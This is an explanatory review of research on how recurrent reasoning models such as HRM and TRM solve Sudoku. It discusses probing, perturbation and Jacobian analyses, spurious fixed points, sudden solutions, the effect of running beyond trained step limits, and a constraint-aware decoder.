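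The box share overstates how closely the spread follows Sudoku's rules, because it includes the disturbed cell itself. When Miyanishi and Morimura left that cell out, the effects on other cells in the same box, row or column were close to chance. This suggests that roughly 30% of the change in HRM stays in the disturbed cell and the rest spreads over the grid with little relation to Sudoku's rules.

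Their Jacobian calculations, which describe the effects of very small changes, give a different result. In HRM, 28.9% of the effect of a small change to z_L stays in the same cell, compared with 20.5% for z_H, so by this measure the high-level state has a somewhat wider reach. About a quarter of the influence between different cells of z_L runs along columns, compared with 7.5% expected by chance. In TRM, the share that stays in the same cell is nearly equal for the two states, at 37.2% and 36.8%.

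Large random noise may push a state so far from its normal values that the network no longer treats it as a digit, which could hide connections that matter in ordinary runs. The Jacobian avoids this problem but can't predict what happens when a cell changes from one digit to another. Replacing a cell's state with the state for a different digit would be closer to what happens in a real run.

Miyanishi and Morimura don't regard reach as a fixed property of either state, because it depends on the task, the size of the disturbance and the number of updates. Even a clear difference in reach would be weak evidence about planning, because a draft answer should also affect much of the grid. Every digit in a Sudoku constrains twenty other cells directly and the rest indirectly.

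### A Sudoku model in which the probes matter

Probes can identify directions that a network uses. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, studied an ordinary eight-layer Transformer that solves Sudoku by writing one placement at a time, such as a 5 in row 1, column 1. They trained it on the step-by-step work of a conventional solver, including its guesses and backtracking. It solves 97.5% of its test puzzles, which are not from Sudoku-Extreme.

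Kniazev and Fijalkow first tried to read the digit in each cell from the network's internal state and succeeded only about 80% of the time. They then trained 243 probes to detect whether a given digit already appears in a given unit (a row, column or box). In the middle layers, these probes were right about all 27 units at once. The network apparently represents which digits each unit already contains, the information needed to decide where a digit can still go.

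To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers took 300 positions in which it was about to place a digit. They changed the state along only three directions, so that it represented the digit as already present in the cell's row, column and box. The score of that move, which averaged 16.8 before the change, fell by as much as 24.8, and the network chose a different move in over 99% of cases.

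Some of this experiment's effect may have nothing to do with the meaning of the directions, because the same change in the earliest layer, before the probes can read the units reliably, already lowers the score by 14.0 and almost always changes the move. Two further experiments have better controls. In the first, removing one attention head, a component that passes information between positions, made illegal placements more likely in the head's own part of the grid but not in a comparable part elsewhere. The second used 91 neurons in the last layer that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Silencing the neurons for one such cell reduced the probability of the correct placement by 0.59, while the score of another cell on the same board that also had only one possible digit rose slightly.

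The contrast with HRM partly reflects different methods. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced a value with one that had a different meaning, whereas Rodrigues and Kang deleted a direction, which removes information without adding false information. The probes also had different targets. Nobody trained a probe to test whether HRM's state for a cell records which digits its row, column and box already contain. In the ordinary Transformer, probing for this information made the difference between perfect and mediocre readings.

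The ordinary Transformer was trained on solving steps and has to choose one cell at a time, while HRM was trained only on finished solutions and fills in the whole grid at once. HRM could therefore represent the rules quite differently, and it has less need to determine which cell to fill next.

### Looking for subgoals

It seems unlikely that HRM depends on subgoals or a record of its search kept in z_L between outer steps on Sudoku, because freezing z_L should then have reduced its accuracy. HRM could still keep this information in z_H. The interventions on z_H don't rule this out, because each one changed the draft and any subgoals together.

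The probes and features mostly concerned the clues or the current draft. The search for naked and hidden singles came closest to testing for subgoals, since these are the cells a human solver would fill in next. It would have found a single feature that clearly marked such cells, but it could have missed one that marked them only in combination with others, or one that the autoencoder didn't capture. Very hard puzzles also have few such cells, and rare properties tend to correlate weakly with any feature. Miyanishi and Morimura found an HRM feature whose removal mainly affected two neighboring 3×3 boxes, but most of the influential features showed no such preference. Even that feature could represent the digits in those boxes rather than a decision to work on them.

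A more direct approach would be to train a probe on z_H to predict which cells will change at the next outer step, and compare it with a classifier given only the decoded grid. The comparison is essential because cells with conflicting digits are likely to change, so the grid alone should predict some of the changes. If the probe did much better than the classifier, z_H would contain information about the next changes that the decoded grid doesn't show.

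Researchers could then test whether that information has any effect. The output layer scores about ten symbols, so it depends on only about ten of the 512 directions in each cell's state. Researchers could replace the values along the other directions with values from a different step without changing the printed draft. If the model then worked on different cells, the replaced part would be acting like a subgoal. If the run continued much as before, the draft would be most of what z_H passes on.

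## Sudden solutions and false fixed points in HRM

Rodrigues and Kang's experiments leave little doubt that z_H holds a draft of the Sudoku solution. But their results are averages over hundreds of puzzles, which can't show whether a draft improves a few cells at a time or becomes correct all at once. Ren and Liu looked at single runs in a study they published in January 2026 and revised in March. They conclude that HRM guesses, based on three findings: it fails on some Sudokus that are almost complete, solves hard ones suddenly after many steps without visible progress, and gets stuck at wrong answers.

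They treat an outer step as a function that turns one z_H into the next, and leave out z_L. If z_L carries over between outer steps, z_H alone doesn't determine the next z_H. The omission probably matters little on Sudoku, because Rodrigues and Kang froze z_L with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Failures on nearly complete puzzles

Once HRM has solved a hard test puzzle, later outer steps leave the answer unchanged. Ren and Liu didn't take this as proof that HRM had learned to stay at solutions in general, because the test puzzles are as hard as the training puzzles. They made much easier puzzles by blanking out one row or one cell of a completed Sudoku. Each blank is the only one in its column, so its digit is the one missing from that column.

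HRM keeps a correct answer on only about 75% of such puzzles. In one example with a blank row, its answer was right for the first two outer steps and then became wrong. In another, with one blank cell, HRM never got the grid right. A model that copied the clues could get only that cell wrong, but nothing in HRM's design makes it copy them. It produces all 81 cells again at every step, and Ren and Liu note that it sometimes corrupts the clues.

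If a run goes from a right answer to a wrong one, its state can't have been at a fixed point while the answer was right. This contradicts the assumption behind HRM's training method that the state stops changing at the solution.

### Why training leaves this gap

Ren and Liu attribute the failures to both the training data and the one-step gradient, by which they mean that gradients don't flow between outer steps. Wang and colleagues use the same term for the shortcut within an outer step. Each outer step therefore learns separately to get from its current state to the full solution. All the training puzzles are extremely hard, so HRM can practice finishing an almost complete grid only when one of its earlier steps has produced a good draft. Ren and Liu expect this to happen mostly towards the end of training, which leaves too little time to learn stability.

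They compare this to diffusion models, image generators that normally train on pictures with many levels of noise. HRM's training is like training a diffusion model on only the noisiest pictures and the clean ones.

HRM may fail on puzzles with 72 or 80 clues because it hasn't learned to leave a finished grid unchanged, or because these inputs are too unlike the mostly blank puzzles it trained on. Its behavior on hard puzzles suggests that the unfamiliar input is the cause, since the same weights do leave finished grids unchanged there.

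TRM also blocks gradients between outer steps, so by Ren and Liu's reasoning it should have the same weakness. Krishna and colleagues found that TRM solves most puzzles in an easier set within the first few steps. This doesn't establish whether TRM has the weakness, because an ordinary easy Sudoku still has dozens of blanks.

### Mixing in easier puzzles

To repair the fault, Ren and Liu added several copies of each training puzzle with a random share of the blanks filled in. A puzzle with 55 blanks might reappear with 40, 20 or 3. After this training, HRM no longer failed on simple puzzles or drifted away from correct answers. Its states also followed nearly identical paths for puzzles simplified in the same way, for example by blanking the first row, whatever their digits. Ren and Liu think this may mean HRM had learned more general rules.

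On the hard test puzzles, the exact-solve rate rose from 55.0% (54.5% in the paper's abstract) to 59.9%. HRM already kept its solutions on those puzzles, so the gain must come from solving puzzles that it had previously failed to solve at any step, perhaps because training included completing partial grids, or just because the training puzzles were more varied.

The gain is also modest, at about a ninth of the failures, and two TRM training runs with the same recipe have differed by more than that. HRM's failures on the remaining 40% of puzzles mostly have some other cause.

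### Smooth averages and sudden solutions

Ren and Liu next tracked the loss, which is lower when the output layer gives more probability to the correct digits. A loss of zero means the model is certain of the right digit in every cell. Averaged over the test puzzles, the loss falls smoothly from one outer step to the next, and faster as training progresses.

The loss on a single puzzle, by contrast, drops quickly at first to a fairly low value, then stays nearly flat for many steps. In successful runs it then falls to zero within one or a very few steps, while in failed runs it stays high. Ren and Liu call the sudden fall "grokking", a term for when a network abruptly begins to generalize after long training.

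The average loss can completely hide whether a model solves puzzles suddenly or gradually. Suppose two models each work on 256 puzzles, all with a starting loss of 1. At every step, the sudden model solves a quarter of its unsolved puzzles outright and makes no progress on the others, while the gradual model removes a quarter of the remaining loss from every puzzle.

| Step | Sudden model: puzzles still at loss 1 | Sudden model: average loss | Gradual model: loss on every puzzle |
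|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 192 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 144 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 108 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The two averages are identical at every step, but after step 3 the sudden model has solved 148 puzzles, while the gradual model hasn't fully solved any.

Ren and Liu show the flat stretch in selected runs but don't report how common it is. The Sudoku run that Wang and colleagues decoded only partly fits this pattern, because its errors began to fall again two grids before the final drop.

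Better measurements exist for TRM. Krishna and colleagues aligned runs at the step where each first reached the solution and measured how much each step changed z_H relative to its size. They focused on runs that needed more than 16 outer steps. In the attention version, the median change was 0.24 one step before the solution and 0.88 at the solving step. In 99.3% of these runs, the solving step changed z_H more than any earlier step.

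This is useful evidence because a decoded answer can jump while the state moves smoothly, as it did when we rounded the values in the toy rule. In TRM, the state itself moves unusually far. Many earlier steps also changed the decoded grid, but they changed z_H much less.

However, HRM gets most cells right within the first step or two, before any long flat stretch. Some of these cells are clues, but many are not. Only the correction of the remaining wrong cells is sudden.

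### Four kinds of trajectory

Ren and Liu plotted how the state moves while the loss is flat. For the axes, they used the first two directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of states varies most. They then sorted the paths by eye into four kinds.

| Ren and Liu's name | Path of the state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few steps and stays there | Solved |
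| Non-trivial success | Lingers around one point for many steps, then leaps in a new direction | Solved |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Unsolved |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a point whose decoded grid is wrong | Unsolved |

Ren and Liu take the two non-trivial kinds as evidence that HRM has spurious fixed points, which trap a run temporarily or permanently. They call these traps the main factor limiting HRM's accuracy on Sudoku. (They rarely see a non-trivial success on mazes.) But they give only one example of each kind and no counts, so the paper doesn't show how many failed Sudokus end in a trap and how many never settle.

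Rodrigues and Kang repeated the projection on 200 puzzles, of which HRM solved 93. The solved runs ended in a compact cluster, and the size of their updates fell from about 3.0 to 0.09. The failed runs stayed spread out and kept oscillating.

Rodrigues and Kang present this as quantitative support for spurious attractors, but it supports only part of Ren and Liu's account. A run stuck at a fixed point would stop moving, as a solved run does. Continued oscillation matches trivial failure, which appears to be more common in these data. The same seems to hold for TRM. In the attention version that Krishna and colleagues studied most closely, the median relative change in z_L at step 16 was 0.76 for unsolved puzzles and 0.025 for solved ones. A false attractor could still cause these failures if it is a set of states that the run keeps moving through rather than a single point.

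### What a two-dimensional picture can hide

Rodrigues and Kang's plot shows only the first two components, which account for 57% of the variance. States that overlap in the plot may therefore be far apart in the other components, and a state that appears stationary may be moving along one of them.

The method also tends to exaggerate the contrast between small moves and large jumps. Suppose a run makes ten moves of length 1, each at right angles to all the others, then one jump of length 10, and then stays put for a few steps. The ten small moves take the state about 3.2 units from its start. But the jump accounts for most of the variance, so the first component lies mostly along it, and the small moves barely show up in that direction. On the plot, the run seems to stay near one point and then jump, although it was moving before the jump too. The flat loss doesn't depend on the projection,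 so it still supports the claim that the solution is sudden, but the claim that a fixed point held the run in place is less certain.

Rodrigues and Kang also averaged z_H over all positions before projecting it, which may explain why the solved runs cluster. Every solved Sudoku contains each digit nine times, so if a cell's vector mostly records its digit, all solved grids have nearly the same average regardless of where the digits are.

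### Starting runs between two answers

In one experiment, Ren and Liu took a puzzle that HRM had solved after a long delay and located the correct fixed point and the wrong point where the run had lingered. They then started new runs from many places in the plane of the two components and recorded the direction of the first update and the number of steps to the solution.

A clear border separated the correct fixed point from the false one. HRM reached the solution in one or two steps when it started nearer the correct point. When it started nearer the false one, it stayed there for a long and varying number of steps or never left.

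This is stronger evidence than the trajectories because Ren and Liu chose the starting states themselves. With the same puzzle and weights, the starting state alone determined whether HRM solved the puzzle and how quickly. In ordinary use, z_H always starts from the same values. Whether and how quickly HRM solves a puzzle would then depend on where the puzzle's attractors lie relative to that start.

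Ren and Liu describe both points as attracting nearby states, but the wrong point can't attract all of them. HRM is deterministic, so a run that enters the basin of an attracting fixed point can never leave it, yet the original run left the area around the wrong point and solved the puzzle. The wrong point may attract states in most directions and repel them in at least one. Or there may be no fixed point there, only a region where the state moves slowly.

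A small change to the toy rule produces such a region:

```
z → z − 0.25(z³ − z) + 0.1
```

Adding 0.1 removes the attractor at −1 and leaves only one fixed point, near 1.16. A run from −1 still slows down so much that after 16 steps it has only reached −0.64 and is moving by less than 0.006 per step. It needs about 40 steps to get from −0.7 to −0.5. It then speeds up to almost 0.2 per step and settles near 1.16. Anyone who watched only the first 16 steps could easily conclude that the run was stuck. *Reasoning on the Simplex* points out more generally that a small update doesn't prove the state is at a fixed point.

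Some trained models do have spurious attractors. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* provides 51 computer-checked certificates of them in small models that solve 4×4 Sudokus and represent each cell with only 8 or 16 numbers. Each certificate verifies that, as the input changes gradually, a wrong attracting fixed point meets an unstable one and both vanish. The same happens in the toy rule as the added constant grows from 0. The fixed points at −1 and 0 move towards each other and disappear when the constant passes about 0.096. The researchers chose which cases to certify, so the results show that such points exist but not how common they are. The results also don't carry over directly to HRM, whose states are far larger.

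Ren and Liu also tried to free stuck runs by disturbing the state directly. Disturbances in arbitrary directions typically made the run unstable, although a few led to a solution. A state at an attractor should return to it after a small disturbance, so either these disturbances were large, or the states had directions, not visible in the plot, in which a disturbance grows.

### Counting conflicts

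Ren and Liu suggest that HRM lingers at certain wrong grids because they break few of Sudoku's rules. To measure this, they define a conflict count, E:

```
E = sum of max(0, count − 1)
    over the digits 1 to 9 in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes
```

Here "count" is the number of times a digit appears in a row, column or box. In a short row with the digits 4 4 4 7 7 2, the three 4s contribute 2, the two 7s contribute 1 and the 2 contributes 0, for a total of 3. For a full Sudoku grid, E is the same as the number of repeats listed earlier for the run that Wang and colleagues decoded.

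HRM never receives the solution, but E can be calculated without it, so a network could in principle learn to reduce E. Ren and Liu decoded states around the two rival points and found that the wrong point lay in a shallow dip of E. On the straight line from the wrong point to the correct one, E rises slightly before it falls to zero. Ren and Liu suggest that this barrier helps explain why HRM doesn't leave the wrong point by itself.

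Sudoku can produce such barriers independently of HRM. Swapping two neighboring digits in the same row and box of a solved grid leaves the row and box valid but creates a repeat in each of the two columns, so E is 2. Correcting one of the cells removes the repeat in its column but creates one in the row and another in the box, which raises E to 3. Correcting the other cell as well brings E down to 0.

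A straight line between two states is likely to pass through half-corrected grids like this one, since the cells may switch at different points. We could therefore see the rise even if E had nothing to do with HRM's updates. HRM can also change both cells in a single update, in which case the barrier wouldn't stop it.

Ren and Liu warn that it would be premature to say that HRM optimizes E. The run that Wang and colleagues decoded supports that caution, because E rose over several grids before the solution appeared.

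E also doesn't depend on the clues, so it is zero for any grid that obeys the rules, including one in which a clue has been overwritten. The wrong Sudoku answer where a run almost stopped in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* was such a grid. E alone can't explain why a run would stay there rather than move to the solution.

### The argument for guessing

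Ren and Liu describe this behavior as "guessing." In a delayed success, most steps leave the loss nearly unchanged, so the steps don't seem to build on one another. HRM needs only a step or two when it starts near the solution, which suggests that the long delay wasn't necessary. HRM also stays at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one closest to its start, and shows no sign of a strategy for finding a better one. Giving HRM several attempts at a puzzle raises its accuracy, and Ren and Liu expect the number of attempts to matter less for deliberate reasoning.

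They contrast guessing with reasoning, by which they mean approaching the solution gradually. By that standard, a conventional backtracking solver doesn't reason either, because its number of correct cells can stay low for a long time and then rise sharply, even though it searches systematically. We therefore can't tell guessing from systematic search by how the number of correct cells changes over time.

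The idea that HRM always stays at its first fixed point also conflicts with the delayed successes, in which it leaves an incorrect fixed point. The failed runs that keep oscillating don't fit this idea well either, since they haven't settled at any fixed point.

### One decisive cell

A flat loss may also conceal useful work. Suppose four blank cells form a ring in which each cell must differ from its two neighbors, and each has two digits left:

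```
cell             A      B      C      D
candidates      1 2    2 3    3 4    1 4
if A is 1        1      2      3      4
if A is 2        2      3      4      1
```

The digit in A determines the digits in the other three cells. Until the model has settled A, a well-calibrated output layer gives each candidate a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69 per cell. Once A is settled, the loss can fall to zero in all four cells. The loss curve is therefore flat and then drops, whether the model was computing A from the rest of the grid during the flat stretch or drifting until it favored one digit by chance.

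HRM could work through a chain of consequences several times longer than this one in a single outer step, because each outer step passes the state through 24 layers and each layer lets the cells exchange information. In this process, called constraint propagation, each settled cell rules out digits in other cells until those are settled too.

*Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* provides evidence that hard Sudokus contain decisive cells. It describes a different neural network, which first settled into a state that left some digits of a hard puzzle undecided. In the first column, only two cells could still hold the 9. Fixing a 9 in one of them, as if it were a clue, led the network to the complete solution. Some puzzles needed more than one guess, but none of the difficult puzzles examined this way required a tree of guesses more than two levels deep.

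If HRM solves puzzles like this, a sudden solution could come from a lucky guess in one cell followed by correct deductions in many others. Alternatively, the model might deduce the decisive cell during the flat stretch. In that case, we'd expect that stretch to be longer for puzzles that require longer chains of deduction.

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports that in another recurrent network that solves Sudokus, the number of updates before the solution rises with the length of the deduction chain (correlation 0.85), as it would if the network made its deductions one after another. Ren and Liu don't report a comparable test for HRM. Krishna and colleagues found that TRM doesn't take longer on puzzles that make a conventional solver backtrack more often, but backtracking and chain length measure different kinds of difficulty.

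The best evidence that HRM guesses comes from renaming the digits. If every 3 becomes a 7 and every 7 a 3, the puzzle requires the same deductions. A model that reliably worked out the decisive cell should therefore solve both versions or neither, but Ren and Liu found that HRM often solved a renamed copy of a puzzle it had failed. Its success must depend partly on something other than the puzzle's logic. HRM could still be deducing imperfectly, because it learns a separate vector for each digit and so might make different mistakes with different digits.

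A more direct test would check whether HRM gets closer to the solution during the flat stretch. Researchers could add many different small random disturbances to z_H at an early and a late point of the stretch, and count how many more steps HRM needs each time. Runs from the late point should finish sooner if HRM is making gradual progress, but should take about as long as runs from the early point if reaching the solution depends on a chance move.

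## Running the Tiny Recursive Model past its 16 steps

A Sudoku run that still has the wrong answer at step 16 may be stuck or may need more time. To find out which, Krishna and colleagues let TRM continue to step 512, and it solved most of the puzzles it had missed at step 16.

TRM applies the same rule at every outer step, so it can run longer without retraining. The released code resets both states when a run reaches its limit, so Krishna and colleagues raised the limit to 512 outer steps, which allows 10,752 inner updates per puzzle instead of the usual 336.

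The tests used 1,000 hard Sudokus and two sets of trained weights that Xin Gao had published online, one for the attention version of TRM and one for the MLP version.

| Version | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 | Unsolved at step 16 | Of these, solved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 59.2% | 87.5% | 408 | 283 (69%) |
| MLP | 74.4% | 91.9% | 256 | 175 (68%) |

The percentages include every puzzle the model solved at least once. Counting only answers correct at step 512 gives the same totals.

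### Why these scores don't compare with the published ones

Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 74.7% accuracy for the attention version and 87.4% for the MLP version, both after 16 steps. Her test set has 422,786 puzzles from a pool in which about 27% came from easy collections. The 1,000 puzzles in the longer runs all come from a single list of the hardest Sudokus that members of a puzzle forum had collected. The conventional solver tdoku averages 29 guesses per puzzle on this list and 22 on Sudoku-Extreme. The weights also come from different training runs.

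Comparing the same weights at step 16 and step 512 shows the effect of the extra steps. The attention version's 87.5% is not comparable with the MLP version's published 87.4%, because the two figures come from different networks, different puzzles and runs of very different lengths. At 16 steps, the same run length as in the published results, both versions score 13 to 16 points below their published figures.

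Krishna and colleagues also ran a second set of attention weights, which they call Attention-B. With extra steps, its accuracy rose from 52.1% to 72.6%, as it solved 43% of the puzzles it had missed at step 16. The extra steps helped all three models, but the share of failures they fixed varied a lot, even between two models with the same design.

Other recursive models also benefit from running longer than they did in training. Hakimi (2026), in *Form Follows Function*, trained a version of TRM with the loss computed only at the last step, then ran it for up to about 20,000 steps. It solved 97.5% of Sudoku-Extreme, though Glass and colleagues point out that it had trained on 3.8 million puzzles rather than 1,000. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) reports that another model's accuracy on harder Sudokus rose from 19% to 34% with extra steps, but also finds that extra steps can make answers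 worse. Whether they help depends on how the trained update behaves, so each model has to be tested.

### When the late solutions arrive

Krishna and colleagues sort the puzzles into three groups. For the attention version, 592 are early (solved by step 16), 283 are late (solved between steps 17 and 512) and 125 are persistent (still unsolved at step 512). It solves half of the late puzzles by step 62 and three quarters by step 130. The MLP version is somewhat faster, with a median of 43 steps for its late puzzles and 3 for its early ones.

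From these figures we can estimate how likely an unsolved puzzle is to be solved at the next step.

| Steps | Unsolved at the start | Solved in this period | Chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1,000 | 592 | 5.4% |
| 17–32 | 408 | 68 | 1.1% |
| 33–62 | 340 | about 74 | 0.8% |
| 63–130 | about 266 | about 70 | 0.4% |
| 131–512 | about 196 | about 71 | 0.1% |

The last column falls about fiftyfold, whereas it would stay constant if each step were a fresh guess with the same chance of success on every puzzle. Some puzzles may be much easier for the model than others, so the ones still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. Individual runs may also become less likely to succeed over time, for example because they start to repeat themselves. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

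These runs show that 512 steps is an arbitrary place to stop. If the last rate held, another 512 steps would solve roughly 55 of the 125 persistent puzzles. The rate has been falling, so the real number would probably be lower. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what the runs would eventually do.

### Lining up the runs at their solutions

Averaging runs at a fixed step would blur whatever happens when a puzzle is solved, so Krishna and colleagues renumber each run's steps to put its first correct answer at step 0. For a puzzle solved at step 62, step 61 becomes −1 and step 63 becomes +1.

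In the attention version's late runs, z_H's median relative update jumps from 0.238 at step −1 to 0.878 at step 0, then falls by more than a factor of ten. If z_H keeps the same length, the updates at steps −1 and 0 turn it by about 14 and 52 degrees. The MLP version has the same peak. In 99.4% of its late runs, z_H moves further at the solving step than at any earlier one.

The low-level state, z_L, behaves less consistently. The solving step is the largest z_L update so far in 35% of the attention version's late runs and 74% of the MLP version's. In both versions, z_L changes much less after the solving step.

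The size of the updates barely indicates that a solution is near. In the MLP version, z_L moves about as much in the last eight steps before the solution as in the eight before those, with a median difference of 0.006. The early and late groups also follow nearly the same curve when aligned at the step where each puzzle is solved, even though the early group typically solves its puzzles within a few steps and the late group takes dozens or hundreds.

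The drafts could be improving even if the movement is constant, just as a person walking towards a door at a steady pace gets closer every second. To check, we'd need the number of wrong cells at steps −10, −9 and so on, lined up in the same way. Krishna and colleagues report that accuracy on the blank cells rises over the MLP runs as a whole, but this is an average over all puzzles, so it could rise just because more of them are finished.

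It's also unclear what the large update at the solving step (step 0) consists of. Earlier steps that change the decoded grid move z_H much less, but they may also change far fewer cells. If TRM's z_H contains the digits of the draft, as HRM's does, replacing twenty digits at once should move it much further than replacing two. Comparing the solving step with earlier steps that changed as many cells would show whether the update does anything besides replace digits.

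### Solutions that last

TRM almost never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Of the 875 puzzles that the attention version solves, 859 stay solved at every later step. The other 16 become wrong temporarily, but all are correct again by step 512. The MLP version never loses any of its 919 solutions, and Attention-B keeps 719 of 727. The model ran for hundreds of steps after reaching most of these answers, far more than it ever ran for in training.

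The decoded answer can stay the same even if the state keeps moving slightly. How far the state can move without changing the answer depends on the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores in a cell. According to a condition derived in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, further steps can't change the answer if each step's movement is small compared with the margin. Many small steps in one direction could still add up to a large change, so it matters that the steps keep shrinking. If each step is at most half as long as the one before, the total remaining movement is at most twice the length of the next step.

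At step 512, updates in the late group are as small as those in the early group, while updates in the persistent group are still large. Most persistent runs therefore don't look like cases where the model has settled on a wrong answer.

### The gain along the path and the largest gain

To find out whether the solved states are stable, Krishna and colleagues calculated how one outer step would change small disturbances. They treat z_H and z_L as one state with 99,328 numbers and use the step's Jacobian, J, to compute the gain in two directions, the one in which the state is about to move and the one J stretches most. If the gain in the first direction is 0.25, the next step should be about a quarter as long as the present one, provided the steps are small enough for J to describe them well.

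The full matrix would have almost ten billion entries, so they never wrote it out. To find the largest gain, they started with a trial direction and repeatedly multiplied it by J and by J's transpose, which turns it towards the direction J stretches most. They did this at five steps for each of 150 puzzles, 50 from each group. These are the medians for the attention version.

| Step | Group | Gain along the direction of travel | States where that gain is below 1 | Largest gain |
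|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Early | 0.83 | 74% | 25.7 |
| 16 | Late | 2.28 | 24% | 392.2 |
| 16 | Persistent | 3.44 | 12% | 529.4 |
| 512 | Early | 0.25 | 96% | 26.8 |
| 512 | Late | 0.31 | 92% | 26.9 |
| 512 | Persistent | 2.09 | 30% | 316.9 |

At step 16 the late group resembles the persistent group. By step 512, when the model has solved all the late puzzles, the late group is nearly indistinguishable from the early group. But the largest gain is above 1 at every state examined, so even at solved states a small disturbance in some direction grows at the next step.

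The gains above 1 are good evidence that the unsolved states are unstable, but they don't predict how far the next step will go. Late runs keep making steps of roughly constant size until they reach the solution, although a gain of 2.28 suggests that each step should be more than twice as long as the last. These steps are too large for J to predict. At step 16, z_L typically moves by 76% of its own length.

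Krishna and colleagues describe the solved states as stable along the path that the run follows, but their controls suggest that the states are also stable in other directions. At step 512, the typical gain is about 0.02 for directions confined to z_L, compared with 0.25 to 0.31 along the direction of travel. In the MLP version, disturbances in random directions also shrink more than those along the path.

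We'd expect this of a state that is settling. Suppose a state moves equally in two directions, and each step multiplies the movement in one by 0.9 and in the other by 0.1. After three steps, the movements are 0.729 and 0.001 of their original size, so nearly all the remaining movement is in the direction that shrinks more slowly. A settling state is therefore likely to be moving in one of its less stable directions. Most small disturbances to a solved TRM state apparently shrink quickly, and only a few directions expand.

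### How a disturbance can grow and then disappear

A largest gain of 27 sounds incompatible with a solution that lasts for hundreds of steps. A 2×2 matrix shows how both can be true:

```
M = [ 0.5   27  ]        M·(1, 0) = (0.5, 0)
    [ 0     0.5 ]        M·(0, 1) = (27, 0.5)
```

M halves a disturbance to the first number. A disturbance to the second number becomes 27 times as long in one step, because M copies it into the first number at 27 times its size. But M also halves the second number itself, so it has less to copy at every step. After k steps, a disturbance that began as (0, 1) has become:

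```
( 27 · k · 0.5^(k−1) ,  0.5^k )
```

| Step | First number | Second number | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 27 | 0.5 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.25 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 0.0625 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 1.69 | 0.004 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.00002 | 0.013 |

Matrices that can do this are called non-normal. In *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019) built recurrent networks with a non-normal part to make them more expressive. Krishna and colleagues cite this work as a possible explanation for what they see in TRM, but they didn't test whether it applies.

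The attention version behaves in a broadly similar way. Krishna and colleagues disturbed solved states by one ten-thousandth of their length, in the direction that expands most, and let the model continue. The disturbance typically grew to about 24 times its original size after one step, but had shrunk to a tenth of its original size after 16 steps.

The most expanding direction also lies almost entirely in z_H, while 85% of the amplified result, measured by squared length, is in z_L. In the analogy with M, the second number corresponds to z_H and the first to z_L. The amplified result has almost no overlap with the most expanding direction at the next step, so the model doesn't multiply it by 27 again. The analogy is still loose, because M is the same at every step, whereas TRM's Jacobian changes with the state.

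About 0.6% of a typical step's length points in the expanding direction, twice as much as for a random direction, so the model's own movement doesn't avoid it. Multiplied by 27, this component would contribute about 0.17 of the step's length to the next step. That is sizeable compared with the total gain of 0.25 to 0.31, but too small to make the steps grow. The estimate is rough because it combines medians from different sets of states.

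While a puzzle is unsolved, even a random disturbance to the state grows. In the MLP version, it reaches about 4,000 times its original size within 16 steps, making it comparable in size to the state. Two runs that begin almost identically can therefore reach quite different states before either solves the puzzle.

Small numerical errors may then affect when or whether a run finds the solution within its step limit. The model computes its steps with numbers that keep only two or three significant digits. Krishna and colleagues evaluated the same Attention-B weights twice at 16 steps, and one evaluation solved 531 puzzles while the other solved 521. They don't explain the difference, but they had fixed the method for computing attention in the second evaluation, so different rounding is a likely cause. Although TRM has no random step, its result on a hard puzzle can evidently depend on details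 unrelated to Sudoku.

### Where the versions differ

All three sets of weights show the same pattern of gains, so the pattern isn't specific to one training run or to attention. They differ mostly in how strongly the solved states amplify a disturbance and how long it lasts.

| | Attention | MLP | Attention-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain along the direction of travel, solved | 0.25–0.31 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.21 |
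| Gain along the direction of travel, persistent | 2.09 | 2.82 | 2.16 |
| Largest gain, solved | about 27 | 6.4–6.7 | 17.6–19.0 |
| Largest gain, persistent | 317 | 312 | 284 |
| Disturbance in the most expanding direction, after 1 step | 24.4 times | 6.6 times | 21.1 times |
| The same disturbance after 16 steps | 0.10 times | 1.91 times | 0.10 times |

The MLP version expands the disturbance less at first, but the disturbance lasts longer. This may be because more of the amplified result points in the next step's most expanding direction. The estimate of 1.91 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74. The disturbance had shrunk below its original size in 42% of the states. Its typical size was 0.91 times the original in early puzzles and 3.10 times in late ones. Sixteen steps aren't enough to show whether it eventually dies out everywhere, and these tests used only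 12 puzzles from each group.

The lingering disturbance doesn't seem to affect the answers, since the MLP version is the one that never lost a solution. At twice a ten-thousandth of the state's length, the disturbance is probably too small to change which digit has the highest score in any cell. An answer is stable as long as the decoded digits stay the same, even if some disturbances never die out.

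### Correct digits among the lower choices

Ordinary decoding discards the model's ranking of the digits it doesn't choose. Krishna and colleagues used this ranking in what they call a constraint-aware decoder, which keeps the k digits that TRM scores highest for each blank. A conventional backtracking search then looks for a combination of these digits that agrees with the clues and breaks no rule.

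They applied it to Attention-B's answers at step 16, using the evaluation in which ordinary decoding solved 531 puzzles.

| Digits kept per blank | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 531 |
| 2 | 533 |
| 3 | 537 |
| 4 | 754 |
| 9 | 1,000 |

With four digits allowed per blank, the decoder recovers 223 puzzles that ordinary decoding missed. Krishna and colleagues conclude that useful alternatives remain in the scores. They are right, but much of the recovery is due to the search, which solves every puzzle without using TRM's scores when all nine digits are allowed. The decoder shows something about what TRM's scores contain, but it isn't a better way to solve Sudokus.

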